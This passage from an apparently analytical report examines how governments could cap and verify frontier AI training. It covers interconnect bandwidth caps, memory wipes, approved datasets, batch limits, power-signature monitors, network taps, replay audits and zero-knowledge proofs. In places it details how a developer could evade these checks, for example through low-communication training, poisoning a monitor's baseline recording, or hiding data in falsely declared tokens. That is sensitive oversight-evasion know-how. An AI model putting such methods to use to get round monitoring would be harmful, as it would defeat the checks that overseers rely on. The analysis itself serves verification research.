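Lucid rounds this down to 350 and treats it as a lower bound. A 350-fold slowdown would stretch the three-month reference run to about 88 years. Lucid estimates a slowdown of 1,000 to 10,000 times under more realistic assumptions about communication, and 10,000 to 100,000 times for training methods close to today's.

The factor applies to a fixed number of racks, so a developer with more racks would finish sooner. Lucid calculates that 10,000 racks, or 720,000 GPUs, could complete the run in about four years at a factor of 370. The computing time would be worth $50 billion to $100 billion. A government might be able to pay that, but it would have trouble hiding the effort, and its model would be outdated long before the run ended.

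Nobody has tested these AI-assisted estimates on hardware. Lucid calls the slowdown factor of 350 a lower bound because the calculation ignores delays and failures that a real run would have. But Lucid also makes an optimistic assumption about how fast the chips would be in the uncapped run, which raises the factor. At the speed that Fan and colleagues measured on newer chips, the uncapped run would take 11 months. The capped run would still take about 88 years, because the network determines its speed, so the factor would be only about 95, though the cap would deter a developer just as much.

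Lucid also considers what would happen if its other assumptions failed. If two unproven advances in training both succeeded, the factor would fall to about 140. If auditors didn't control which pods share a router, it would fall to between 90 and 220, or to as little as 25 with compression. The second problem is more worrying because a poorly run inspection could cause it without any scientific advance.

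It is much harder to slow the training of smaller models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 8 terabytes during training, so it fits in the fast memory of a single rack. Each rack can train its own copy and share updates only occasionally, which removes the constant traffic that Lucid's estimate depends on. Random routing also becomes much less effective, because every rack holds the same parts of the model.

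Developers have already used this kind of low-communication training for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. If their method worked equally well for a trillion parameters, each rack would have to send about 27 gigabytes after every five minutes of computing. Sending that much at 10 MB/s would take about 46 minutes, so the run would take roughly ten times as long as without a cap.

That figure is no better tested than Lucid's. Covenant-72B is far smaller than the leading models, and its developers trained only 20 copies at once, while a data centre with 440 racks would have to coordinate hundreds. Nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained in the usual way, so the method may need more training to reach the same quality, which would make the true slowdown larger. But researchers are still improving these methods for legitimate reasons, such as training across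 several data centres, and each improvement makes a given cap less effective.

Both calculations depend directly on the cap, so they can be repeated for the three caps discussed for a rack of 72 GPUs:

| Cap per rack | Room for serving | Slowdown for 1 trillion parameters, low-communication training | Slowdown for 60 trillion parameters, Lucid's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | about a fifth of full speed for text | about 90 | about 44,000 |
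| 10 MB/s | text at full speed, few images | about 10 | about 4,400 |
| 125 MB/s | text and images at full speed | less than 2 | 350 |

Under Lucid's cap, a trillion-parameter model would therefore train at more than half its normal speed. Lucid says its estimates cover only models larger than those the pods are built to serve, and that models small enough to train inside one pod need another form of verification. The headline figure of 350 is easy to misread because it describes how well the cap would stop a leap to models ten times today's size. It is little help in judging how the cap would affect the models that companies are training now.

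Memory explains most of the difference between the two columns. The cap affects only the occasional updates when a model fits in one rack, but every token crosses the capped links when it doesn't. The slowdown rises with the number of racks that each copy needs. A copy of a model with 12 trillion parameters, twice the size of today's largest, would occupy four racks. Lucid's formula gives a slowdown factor of about 75 for that model, if each crossing carries as much data as in the larger model.

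A verifier can therefore strengthen the limit by lowering the cap or by making the pods smaller. With half the memory in each pod, more models would have to be split. But smaller pods also serve large models less efficiently, and eventually can't serve them at all. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if a rule forbade companies to run very large models, a data centre could show that it complied by dividing its chips into pods of four. Meta's Llama 3 405B doesn't fit on even eight H100 chips at 16 bits per parameter.

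No cap affects a run that stays within a single pod. At the speed Lucid assumes, one rack could perform 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold, in about 13 months, but would need 110 years to complete the reference run. This weakness is tolerable as long as dangerous models need far more than 10^25 FLOP, but it becomes more serious as algorithms improve and racks get faster.

A traffic cap slows reinforcement learning less than it slows pretraining.

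### Wiping the memory

Low-communication training works only if each rack keeps its copy of the model and improves it over a long period. A verifier could prevent this by having every rack erase its memory at regular intervals and then reload only approved files. With daily wipes and a cap of 10 MB/s, a rack could send at most 864 gigabytes between wipes, less than one full gradient for a trillion-parameter model, and it would lose any training progress it had not sent. Restoring the 8 terabytes needed to continue training would take more than nine days through the capped link, so the next wipe would always happen before the rack had finished.

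At 125 MB/s, restoring the same data takes about 18 hours. A secret run would still lose most of its time to daily wipes, but it would lose only about a tenth to weekly ones. Wipes are therefore most useful when combined with a tight cap.

The owner of a rack has to prove that everything on it has been erased, and the verifier can't trust the machine's own report. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test of one solution, called a proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends the machine a short random number, which the machine uses to calculate a very long series of values that fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. If the machine has kept other data in some of those locations, it has to recalculate the missing values, which it can't do in time.

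To make recalculation slow enough, each value depends on many earlier ones. Amodo's processor could carry out about 40,900 of the necessary calculations in a thousandth of a second, so the company arranged the series in such a way that recovering any value takes at least 65,536. This greatly increases the work for an honest machine as well. In the basic version, filling 130 gibibytes of ordinary memory would require about 2,000 times as many calculations as there are values to store:

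**9.1 × 10^12 calculations ÷ (4.09 × 10^7 per second) ≈ 61 hours**

Amodo shortened this by dividing the memory into small sections with a separate series for each. It estimates that one tray of a GB200 rack would take 43 minutes, based on measurements on a machine with H200 chips. All the trays have to erase their memory at the same time, or the owner could move data from one to another. A whole rack should therefore take about as long as a single tray.

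Disks are much slower. Amodo filled a 1-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB/s. After the first 12 gibibytes, the speed fell to between 70 and 180 mebibytes per second, and filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. Amodo estimates that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take more than 24 hours. It scaled this figure up from the one drive and didn't wipe a complete rack, and writing to several drives in parallel might reduce the time considerably.

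Whether wipes are practical depends on how long they take. A 43-minute daily wipe would take up 3% of a rack's time, plus the time to reload the model. A 24-hour wipe would leave a rack no time to serve anyone if done daily, and would take up a seventh of its time if done weekly. The obvious remedy is to keep the disks outside the pods, and Amodo is looking into data centre layouts that would allow it.

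A small amount of memory can't be wiped because it holds the software that carries out the wipe. Amodo expects to keep this below one gibibyte, which is tiny compared with the terabytes that a training run has to preserve. It has not yet found a way to wipe the network switches, which have their own memory, or measured how long the verifier's questions would take.

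## Controlling which data enter a run, and how fast

A rule can also apply to the training data instead of the machines. It could restrict which text a developer may use, or how many tokens a training run may process per hour. Whoever enforces the rule needs a place to inspect or count the data between its source and the chips.

### From source to training step

A developer collects text from websites, code repositories, books and other sources, and generates more with AI models. Filtering software removes duplicates, spam and other unwanted material. The developer then converts the remaining documents into tokens and divides the tokens among many files, called shards. During the run, a program called the data loader reads the shards and assembles the batch for each step.

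Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe their loader in detail because they want outsiders to be able to repeat any step of their run. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and published all its pretraining data. The loader works in four stages:

1. A random number generator picks the source of the next document, such as web pages or code, in fixed proportions.
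2. Other generators shuffle the shards of each source and the documents in each shard.
3. The loader joins the documents into one long stream, with a separator after each, and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens.
4. Each training step takes the next group of windows, which the machines divide among themselves.

The generators start from published numbers, so the data stream is the same every time. With an ordinary loader, the order changes when the developer adds or removes machines, which makes it much harder to establish afterwards what the model read at a given step. Gensyn's loader also saves its position in the stream so that it can resume after a crash. A verifier who trusted this record could read it at two different times and calculate how fast the run used data between them.

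### How the feed rate and the compute rate are linked

A model needs a fixed amount of computing for each token, so the speed of the chips determines how fast they can use text:

**tokens per second = compute rate ÷ FLOP per token = batch size × steps per second**

At the reference run's 5.3 million tokens per second, a batch of ten million tokens takes 1.9 seconds, and the run has four million steps.

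If the loader delivers only half as many tokens per second, the chips spend half their time waiting, and the run occupies twice as many chip-hours. The developer would probably move half the racks to other work and still finish in six months. Limiting the feed therefore delays this run but doesn't reduce the company's total computing.

### What a smaller batch does to the model

A verifier could also limit the number of tokens in each step. Unlike a slower feed, this changes how the model learns.

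The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient for all the training text. A larger batch gives a better estimate, but with diminishing returns. According to *Power Lines* (2025), doubling a small batch halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, so the total number of tokens stays the same. Above the critical batch size, the developer increasingly wastes tokens. A formula from 2018, cited by Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, can be written as

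**tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)**

A run needs twice the minimum number of tokens at the critical batch size, but only 10% more than the minimum at a tenth of that size.

By this formula, the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of the data. But experiments with AdamW, a common optimisation algorithm, have found that the best batch grows with the amount of training data. Schaipp therefore fits a different formula to 246 training results:

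**loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ**

N is the number of parameters, M the tokens per batch and K the number of steps. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. When the total number of tokens is fixed, a larger batch leaves fewer steps, and the best batch balances the last two terms. Schaipp compares the result with earlier estimates, which can all be applied to the 40 trillion tokens of the reference run:

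| Estimate | Formula for D training tokens | Batch for 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best batch, *Power Lines*, for sequences of 4,096 tokens | 125 × D^0.383 | 20 million |
| Best batch, Schaipp | 0.667 × D^0.566 | 33 million |
| Best batch, DeepSeek | 0.086 × D^0.688 | 200 million |
| Critical batch, quoted in *Power Lines* | 22.91 × D^0.47 | 57 million |

These figures are extrapolated far beyond the runs on which the formulas are based, and estimates of the best batch size differ by a factor of ten, so a regulator couldn't use them to define a normal batch size. Precision matters less to the developer, because Schaipp finds that any batch size within a roughly fourfold range wastes at most 5% of the compute.

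Even much smaller batches may do little harm. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, with batches as small as a single sequence. For the same compute, small batches did as well as large ones or better, once the researchers adjusted how long past gradients influence the optimiser. They also repeated an earlier experiment in which small batches had performed badly, and traced the problem to this setting. If the same problem affected the runs behind the table, the table's best batch sizes are too large.

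*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that, in runs of 10.4 billion tokens, the best loss hardly changed between batches of 256,000 and two million tokens.

The critical batch size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of two models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, and continued training each copy with several batch sizes. The largest batch that did not worsen the loss was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. When they began with small batches and doubled the size twice, the smaller model needed 43% fewer steps and ended with a slightly better loss. A cap on batch size would prevent this saving, mainly after the early part of the run.

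A cap on tokens per step would therefore mostly lead to more steps, with little loss of quality. More steps also mean more communication, which could take longer than the computing itself. If the reference run had to use batches of one million tokens, each step would need only 0.19 seconds of computing. Exchanging the 60-terabyte gradient would take at least 0.23 seconds, even if every GPU had the 800-gigabit backend connection of Meta's data centre.

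To set the speed directly, a verifier would have to limit both tokens per step and steps per hour. At ten million tokens per step and 900 steps per hour, the reference run would take 185 days. In low-communication training, the verifier would have to add up the tokens processed by every group of machines.

A limit on tokens still leaves the developer free to train a larger model. In Schaipp's formula, loss falls as parameters are added, even if the amount of training text stays the same. A model with twice as many active parameters needs twice as much compute per token, so it would keep all 440 racks busy at half the normal feed rate and use 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in six months. A token limit therefore limits compute only if the rule also fixes the model's size or caps the FLOP.

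### Why a limit on bytes misses the training data

Counting bytes where the cables enter the building would be simpler than counting tokens inside the run. But text is too compact for this to work. At four bytes per token, the reference run reads

**40 × 10^12 tokens × 4 bytes = 160 terabytes**

Spread over three months, that is the 21 MB/s calculated earlier, or 48 kB/s per rack. If the same 440 racks were honestly serving text at Lucid Computing's maximum of 1.8 MB/s each, they could take in about 800 MB/s, 38 times the training rate.

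Most of this gap arises because the reference model has ten times as many active parameters as the model Lucid assumes the racks are serving, and because training takes three times as much computing per token as reading a prompt. The rest comes from a slightly higher assumed utilisation for serving. Even if the two models were the same size, a rack computing at the same speed would need only about a third as much text for training as for reading prompts.

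Real services don't read prompts at full speed all the time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, divides the 480 trillion tokens that Google processed per month by the company's estimated number of chips, which gives about 20 kB/s for a rack equivalent to 100 H100 chips. A rack of 72 GB200 chips is more powerful, and some of Google's chips were presumably not serving users, so a busy GB200 rack probably needs close to the 48 kB/s of the training feed. The post suggests a limit of 100 kB/s per rack, close to the lowest that wouldn't disrupt current serving. This limit would block the exchange of gradients but not the training text, which needs less than half of that rate.

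The developer could also bring in the data before the run. At 800 MB/s, all 160 terabytes would arrive in 56 hours. The 440 racks could store eleven times that much, even with the 4 terabytes per rack that Lucid's design allows. A rule on data therefore has to apply to the contents of the files or to the tokens that the loader passes to the model.

### Approved datasets

A verifier can identify a file by its cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. An authority could publish the hashes of the files in approved datasets, and the data loader could refuse any file whose hash isn't listed.

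The list would be small. If the developer hashed every window of 4,096 tokens, the reference dataset would have about ten billion hashes of 32 bytes each, or 310 gigabytes. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains, reduces the entry for a whole dataset to 32 bytes. The developer can later prove that a particular window belongs to the dataset by revealing a few dozen hashes.

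Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use hashes to tie a dataset to a particular run. They introduced the term "proof of training data" for any method by which a developer can convince a verifier that certain data produced a model. In their method, the developer combines the hashes of all documents with a random number:

**seed = hash(hash of document 1, hash of document 2, …, random number)**

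This seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. If the developer later declares a dataset that differs by even a single bit, the order no longer matches the run.

An approved list of pretraining data is still only a proposal, though some of its components exist. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data and check that a developer used no other dataset. According to the paper, a developer could evade this check by first training on private data and then presenting the result as a newly initialized model. The trust would also have to check the starting parameters.

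The list would also require companies to show the authority their data, which they regard as a trade secret. A hash can keep the text secret from the public, but the authority would have to inspect the text before approving it. The developer could also train on the same approved data many times, so a limit on speed would have to count every pass, not just the size of the dataset.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this method because the model writes much of its training text during the run, so nobody can approve that text beforehand. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning for this reason. An authority could approve the tasks and the scoring method instead, but the same tasks can produce an unlimited amount of new text.

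### Release in stages

An authority could approve the data one portion at a time and test the model before approving the next. If it divided the reference dataset into ten portions of four trillion tokens, each would last just under nine days at full speed. With two weeks of testing after each of the first nine, the run would take seven months instead of three. The authority could stop the run at any of these pauses, which a simple rate limit does not provide.

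Choi and colleagues provide a way to record such a run. A developer that receives data in batches can calculate a new seed for each batch and continue training from the previous model. They designed the method for data that arrive over time, and don't propose making each delivery depend on a safety test.

The authority couldn't physically withhold most of the data, because the developer would usually have collected it already. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on how states could check each other's AI work, contrasts computing hardware with data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. The authority would therefore be releasing permission to use the data in stages, rather than the data itself, and someone would have to detect training that went ahead without permission.

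### Checking which data a run used

A finished model provides little evidence about its training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that tests on a model can't reliably determine whether a particular piece of data was used to train it. A verifier therefore needs records from the run itself.

Repeating the whole run would show whether the developer's record of its training data is true, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) dismisses this as unworkable, partly because the verifier would need as much compute as the developer. Choi and colleagues look for evidence in the checkpoints instead, which takes less compute. They found that a model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just been trained on. If the record is true, this effect should be strongest for each portion of data at the first checkpoint after it. Their new tests sample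 1% of the data and use 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

The main experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and 8.8 billion tokens of text. The tests exposed both invented checkpoints and data that the developer had declared but not used. They can't reveal undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. The verifier can find such data by repeating part of the run and comparing the result with the next checkpoint, but may miss a modest amount confined to a few parts of the run.

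Later work relies mainly on repeating selected steps. But computers round numbers, and different chips add them in different orders, so an honest repetition can give a slightly different result. Donaghy and colleagues remove these differences by fixing the order of every calculation. Anyone can then repeat a step of their run on a single ordinary machine and compare the result bit for bit. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and propose that many volunteers share the checking.

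In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) accept small differences instead. They measure how much gradients vary between honest runs on different chips and reject gradients outside that range. In their tests on further training of existing models, the method detected every attempt to tamper with the data and added 14.3% to the compute. When they tested three older methods, including the 2023 memorisation test, against a developer who knew how the checks worked, each failed in at least one setting.

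Random checks are effective only if the undeclared data affect many steps. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) has the developer seal its records before it learns which steps the auditor will check. If the auditor picks ten of 200 steps, the chance of selecting at least one that used undeclared data is 5% if there is one such step and 41% if there are ten. *ReplayAudit* reproduced steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning. Its prototype checks the hash and position of each batch. The proof that a batch belongs to the approved dataset has been designed but not implemented.

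If 1% of the reference run's four million steps used undeclared data, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the verifier would have to repeat about 50 steps per check, or 15,000 in all. That is less than 0.4% of the run and would take about four days on the 36 racks needed to hold one copy of the model. But nobody has tried this with a model close to that size, and the verifier would need access to the developer's data, code and parameters.

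Cryptography could in principle remove the need for such access. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the reference run on the same number of machines would take 250 years.

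Proofs that take less computation establish less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs on text chosen by an auditor, but not what data the model was trained on. *ZKPROV* (2025) deals with where the dataset came from but doesn't prove that the developer trained the model correctly.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that a verifier could check the origin of training data today or in the near future. The experiments support this for small models whose developers cooperate. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more cautious about agreements between states. They think that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but might be after five years of serious effort, and that controls on computing hardware are easier to verify than controls on data.

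### Customer data and AI-generated data

AI Futures Project proposes banning customer data and bought AI-generated data from training, to keep the computing reserved for customers from feeding back into it. The bans would also cover any other internal data that a company retains from serving customers.

Google processed 480 trillion tokens in a month, twelve times the 40 trillion that the reference run reads, though much of this is probably repetitive. A company with 50,000 GPUs for developing more capable models, as in the earlier example, could generate 40 trillion tokens in less than a week, by Lucid's estimate of 100,000 tokens per second for each rack. Outside suppliers would be more useful for selecting data. A supplier could have a model attempt difficult problems many times, grade the answers and sell only the good ones, and all that computing would count as service to a customer.

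Hashes do little to help enforce these bans. A hash can reveal an exact copy of a customer's conversation in the training data, but not an edited one, and it can't show whether a person or a model wrote the text. AI Futures Project would therefore rely on people. It thinks interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors who have the same access as privileged employees and could trace where data came from. These rules are proposals that the group wants governments and companies to pilot.

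The stockpiling that the group worries about would let a company start a large run as soon as a pause on training ended. Storing the data would be easy, since the whole reference dataset takes up only 160 terabytes. Stored data would be less useful for reinforcement learning than for pretraining or fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning normally uses answers from a recent version of the model.

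Dating the data wouldn't solve this. A developer can register a text's hash to prove that the text existed by that day, but nobody can prove that it didn't exist earlier. A company could therefore leave its stockpile unregistered until the pause ended and then present it as new. Petrie and Aarne's rule that outside data must be at least three months old would favour a stockpile, because the data would have aged during the pause. A monthly limit on the tokens a run may use would be more effective, since it would apply to both old and new data.

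## Checking that a limit is kept

A limit does little good unless someone can check whether developers keep to it. Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with a similar problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes agreements under which states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors check these declarations with on-site measurements and surveillance, and they also look for undeclared facilities.

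Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work for AI the same way. A verifier has to check that a developer's declarations are true, that its known data centres do nothing beyond what it declared, and that it has no hidden ones. For a rate limit, the verifier would first count the chips and make sure the limiter works. It would then check what the computing was for and search for undeclared compute, meaning chips it doesn't know of or doesn't monitor.

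Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, aimed at computing that occupies thousands of chips for months:

- security features built into the chips
- taps that copy network traffic
- analogue sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each layer should be able to expose a violation on its own. The last three rely on people and could start with little preparation. The first three could provide firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers make substantial progress on many open problems.

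### Counting the chips

A verifier can calculate a site's maximum training speed from the number of chips and the peak speed of each. In 8-bit arithmetic, 20,000 GB200 chips with a peak of 5 petaFLOP/s each can't exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, whatever software they run. If the limit is at or above that figure, an accurate chip count is enough to show that the site complies.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few factories make them. Under a proposed agreement between the United States and China, described in the blog post *Introducing Plan A*, inspectors in those factories would check where each chip goes. Most existing chips sit in data centres that use too much electricity to hide, and sales records from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC could lead inspectors to many of the others. The post gives an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, but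 nobody has tried such a search.

The factories and suppliers are also spread over several countries. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to bargain over access and security guarantees before they cooperate.

### Confirming that the limiter works

The limiter might be a traffic shaper, a licence in a chip's firmware or a token counter in the data loader. Inspectors can test its setting by running a known workload through it and timing how long it takes. Afterwards, cameras and surprise inspections would guard against tampering.

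Rival governments will not trust electronics that the other side has supplied. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build devices that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore relies on small devices that only one side has to trust.

A verifier can supply a network tap to check a limit, but the developer might worry that the tap will send out secrets. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests putting a passive optical splitter on the tap's outgoing cable. The splitter diverts some of the light to the developer's equipment, which can read every bit the tap sends and confirm that the tap does only what it should. Both sides can inspect the splitter because it contains no electronics.

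Security features in the chips could give the most precise evidence, for instance by recording which program a chip has run. But the verifier would have to trust the manufacturer, and might have to replace chips that turned out to be insecure. NVIDIA's version, Confidential Computing, can be used to verify the work of one H100. As of April 2026 it did not support work spread over several GPUs, according to Ansari, so it can't be used to verify a large training run.

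### Measuring from outside

Measuring how much data passes between groups of chips is the least intrusive way to check what the computing was for. The verifier learns how many bytes passed and when, but nothing about their content. Lucid Computing presents traffic limits as a first phase, before a fuller system of taps and recomputation.

Power sensors also reveal little about content, but they can detect training inside a pod, which traffic measurements miss. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests a method called a signature check. The verifier records the electric current a GPU draws during permitted work, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. The check doesn't require examples of forbidden work, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how a developer might disguise a training run.

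The researcher recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip while it sat idle, served a small model or trained it, with some of the training disguised. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed into declared serving, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

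That false alarm rate would be far too high for a large site. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, the 32,000 chips of the reference run would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. A verifier could look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large run has to use many together, but the study tested only one chip. The model had 168 million parameters, and nobody tried to adapt the disguises to this detector.

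The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out a type of work that the developer has declared, the monitor usually raises alarms almost constantly during that work, so the verifier notices the mistake. But if the recording includes some training, the monitor can miss later training without raising any alarm on permitted work. In one test, a recording with about 5% training was enough to hide one form of disguised training completely. The verifier can check a monitor by running known training, but this exposed only some of these failures. Inspectors would therefore have to control the machine while they make the recording.

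Electricity use can also help a verifier estimate how much hidden computing a site could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how tight such an estimate can be. The energy needed for an operation varies with the number format and even with the numbers themselves. The verifier can measure this energy for declared work by repeating the work on its own hardware. The verifier can't do the same for hidden work, because the developer chooses the format and the numbers, so the estimate always has some uncertainty.

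### Recording traffic and replaying a sample

A verifier learns much more if it records the traffic and later repeats some of the work. A typical design has four steps:

1. A tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of machines, adds the time, and gives the verifier a hash of each piece.
2. The developer keeps the contents, or enough information to reconstruct them.
3. The verifier later chooses some hashes at random, and the developer loads the matching contents into an isolated computer at its own site.
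4. That computer runs the declared program on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output.

Hashing the records in advance makes later changes detectable, as in *ReplayAudit*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) argues that if the taps cover all traffic and the developer can account for all of it, the verifier can conclude that the cluster did nothing undeclared. This conclusion applies only to clusters with taps.

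Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the facility's price. Taps on the much faster links inside would cost 0.2 to 1.5%, and would probably have to sample the traffic instead of copying all of it. The technology exists for optical cables, and stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The copper cables inside racks are harder to tap, and preparing to manufacture suitable devices would take at least a year.

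The verifier can replay a very small share of the work and still catch a developer that cheats on a large scale. Suppose it has 1% of the data centre's computing capacity, and replaying a piece of work takes ten times as much computing as the original because the code was written for different chips. It can then replay one piece in 1,000. If k pieces differ from what the developer declared, the chance of catching at least one is

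**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^k**

This comes to 63% for 1,000 false pieces and 95% for 3,000. If each piece is a request of 10,000 tokens to the finished reference model, it takes 8 × 10^16 FLOP, so 3,000 false pieces take 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about one four-millionth of the reference run. At a million tokens per piece, the total would still be one forty-thousandth of that run.

The example works only if the rules limit how much computing one piece may contain. Otherwise, a developer could declare a month of training as a single piece, which the verifier would have only a 0.1% chance of selecting.

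Replay shows only that the declared program ran, so somebody still has to decide whether that program is allowed. No automatic test can correctly classify every possible program as training or serving. A list of approved programs and models avoids this problem, but each new one then needs permission.

### Making the work repeatable

Rounding differences make it harder to replay served requests, as they do for training steps. Serving software processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many customers are waiting, and a different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding.

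In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released software that gives the same result at any batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 repeated runs of one model matched bit for bit, but with a performance overhead of about 61.5%. Thinking Machines now reports an overhead of about 5% for its own training runs, and DeepSeek describes its overhead as minimal.

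*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a method that avoids even that loss of performance for many systems. The developer records the batch size, the type of chip and other details of the run, and the verifier recreates those conditions. The method works on NVIDIA hardware as long as the software avoids operations in which many parts of the chip add to the same number in an unpredictable order. If the sample is small enough, the verifier can imitate the developer's chip in software, which is slow but avoids having to trust a machine containing that chip.

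Companies that use a mix of chips and software may not be able to reproduce results exactly. *DiFR* (2025) accepts small numerical differences and uses statistics to judge whether they are larger than would be expected from an honest company.

### What replay gives away

The isolated computer handles the company's model, its code and its customers' text. If the verifier supplies this computer, it can be sure which program ran, but the company has to worry that the computer will leak this information. By one estimate, physical isolation could limit secret transmission to about a kilobit per second, for less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. At that speed, sending out a model with a trillion parameters would take 250 years, but sending out a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds.

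The company could supply the computer instead. Its secrets would stay on its own machines, but the verifier could no longer read the code and would have to rely on what it could measure from outside.

### Bounding each piece of work

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a rule that such outside measurements can check. The company first fixes the model and the serving program. A workload is compartmentalised if all its traffic then divides into pairs of input and output, with a ceiling on

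- the size of each input
- the size of each output
- the computing needed to get from one to the other

Serving meets these conditions easily. A million-token conversation takes up about 4 megabytes, and the company can reproduce the answer from that text and the fixed model. Training cannot be split into small, independent pieces in this way, because every step depends on all the steps before it. If the developer declared the whole reference run as one piece, that piece would need about 120 million times as much computing as reading the conversation. If it declared each training step separately, the input would have to include the unfinished model and everything needed to train it, which would take up 480 terabytes, also about 120 million times the size of the conversation.

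With gaps this large, the ceilings could be generous to customers and still block a large run. The paper argues that no data centre could pass the check during such a run, even with a training method designed to pass it. The verifier would learn the sizes and the amount of computing, but not the model or the text. The margin is smaller for methods like LoRA, and answers written for reinforcement learning would pass the check. The rule would therefore have to limit how often the company may replace its fixed model.

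### Proof without disclosure

Zero-knowledge proofs could combine the strengths of both kinds of replay. The company would prove that an approved model had produced a particular output, and the verifier would see neither the model nor the code. The obstacle is that the proofs take so long to generate. In a small experiment, proving that a model had produced one token took over a million times as long as producing it. The models were tiny, so the ratio for a large one may differ. Xia and colleagues' ratio for fine-tuning was closer to 1,000.

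Sampling helps here too. A company that set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs could prove one token in a billion. A service like Google's, with 480 trillion tokens a month, would then produce 480,000 proofs a month. A cheating developer could insert about a billion false tokens before it should expect the verifier to pick one. Each false token can carry more than text, because the model also stores perhaps 30 kilobytes of working data for it. A billion could carry some 30 terabytes, or half of one gradient for the reference model.

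This calculation may be too optimistic. Some specialists think that a proof has to cover every earlier token in the conversation, which could multiply the computation needed by another 10,000. The company might avoid this by giving the verifier hashes of its stored working data. Past proof systems have also had bugs that let people prove false statements undetected.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more hopeful about proofs designed for training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, they estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months and that the overhead could be below 10%. If they are right, a verifier could check a total cap without seeing the model. For now, replay is more practical, and the *System overview* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback to adopt if they mature.

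### Rules at home and treaties between rivals

A government that regulates its own companies may need little of the technology for checking limits. It can demand documents, question staff under oath and punish those who lie. A secret training run on thousands of chips involves many employees, any of whom might report it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes placing an independent evaluator inside each leading company. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that this evaluator would have an employee's access during training and could test whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold. Someone with that access could also read the training schedule and the company's records of chip use, which are most of the information needed to check a rate limit or a compute allocation rule. The proposal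 is not US law. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but Chinese rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development.

In a treaty between rivals, the government itself may be cheating. It could order staff to keep quiet, threaten whistleblowers and choose whom inspectors meet. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews have the same weakness. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission, but a third country has trouble judging their evidence. A treaty therefore needs physical measurements as well.

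### Plan A and undeclared compute

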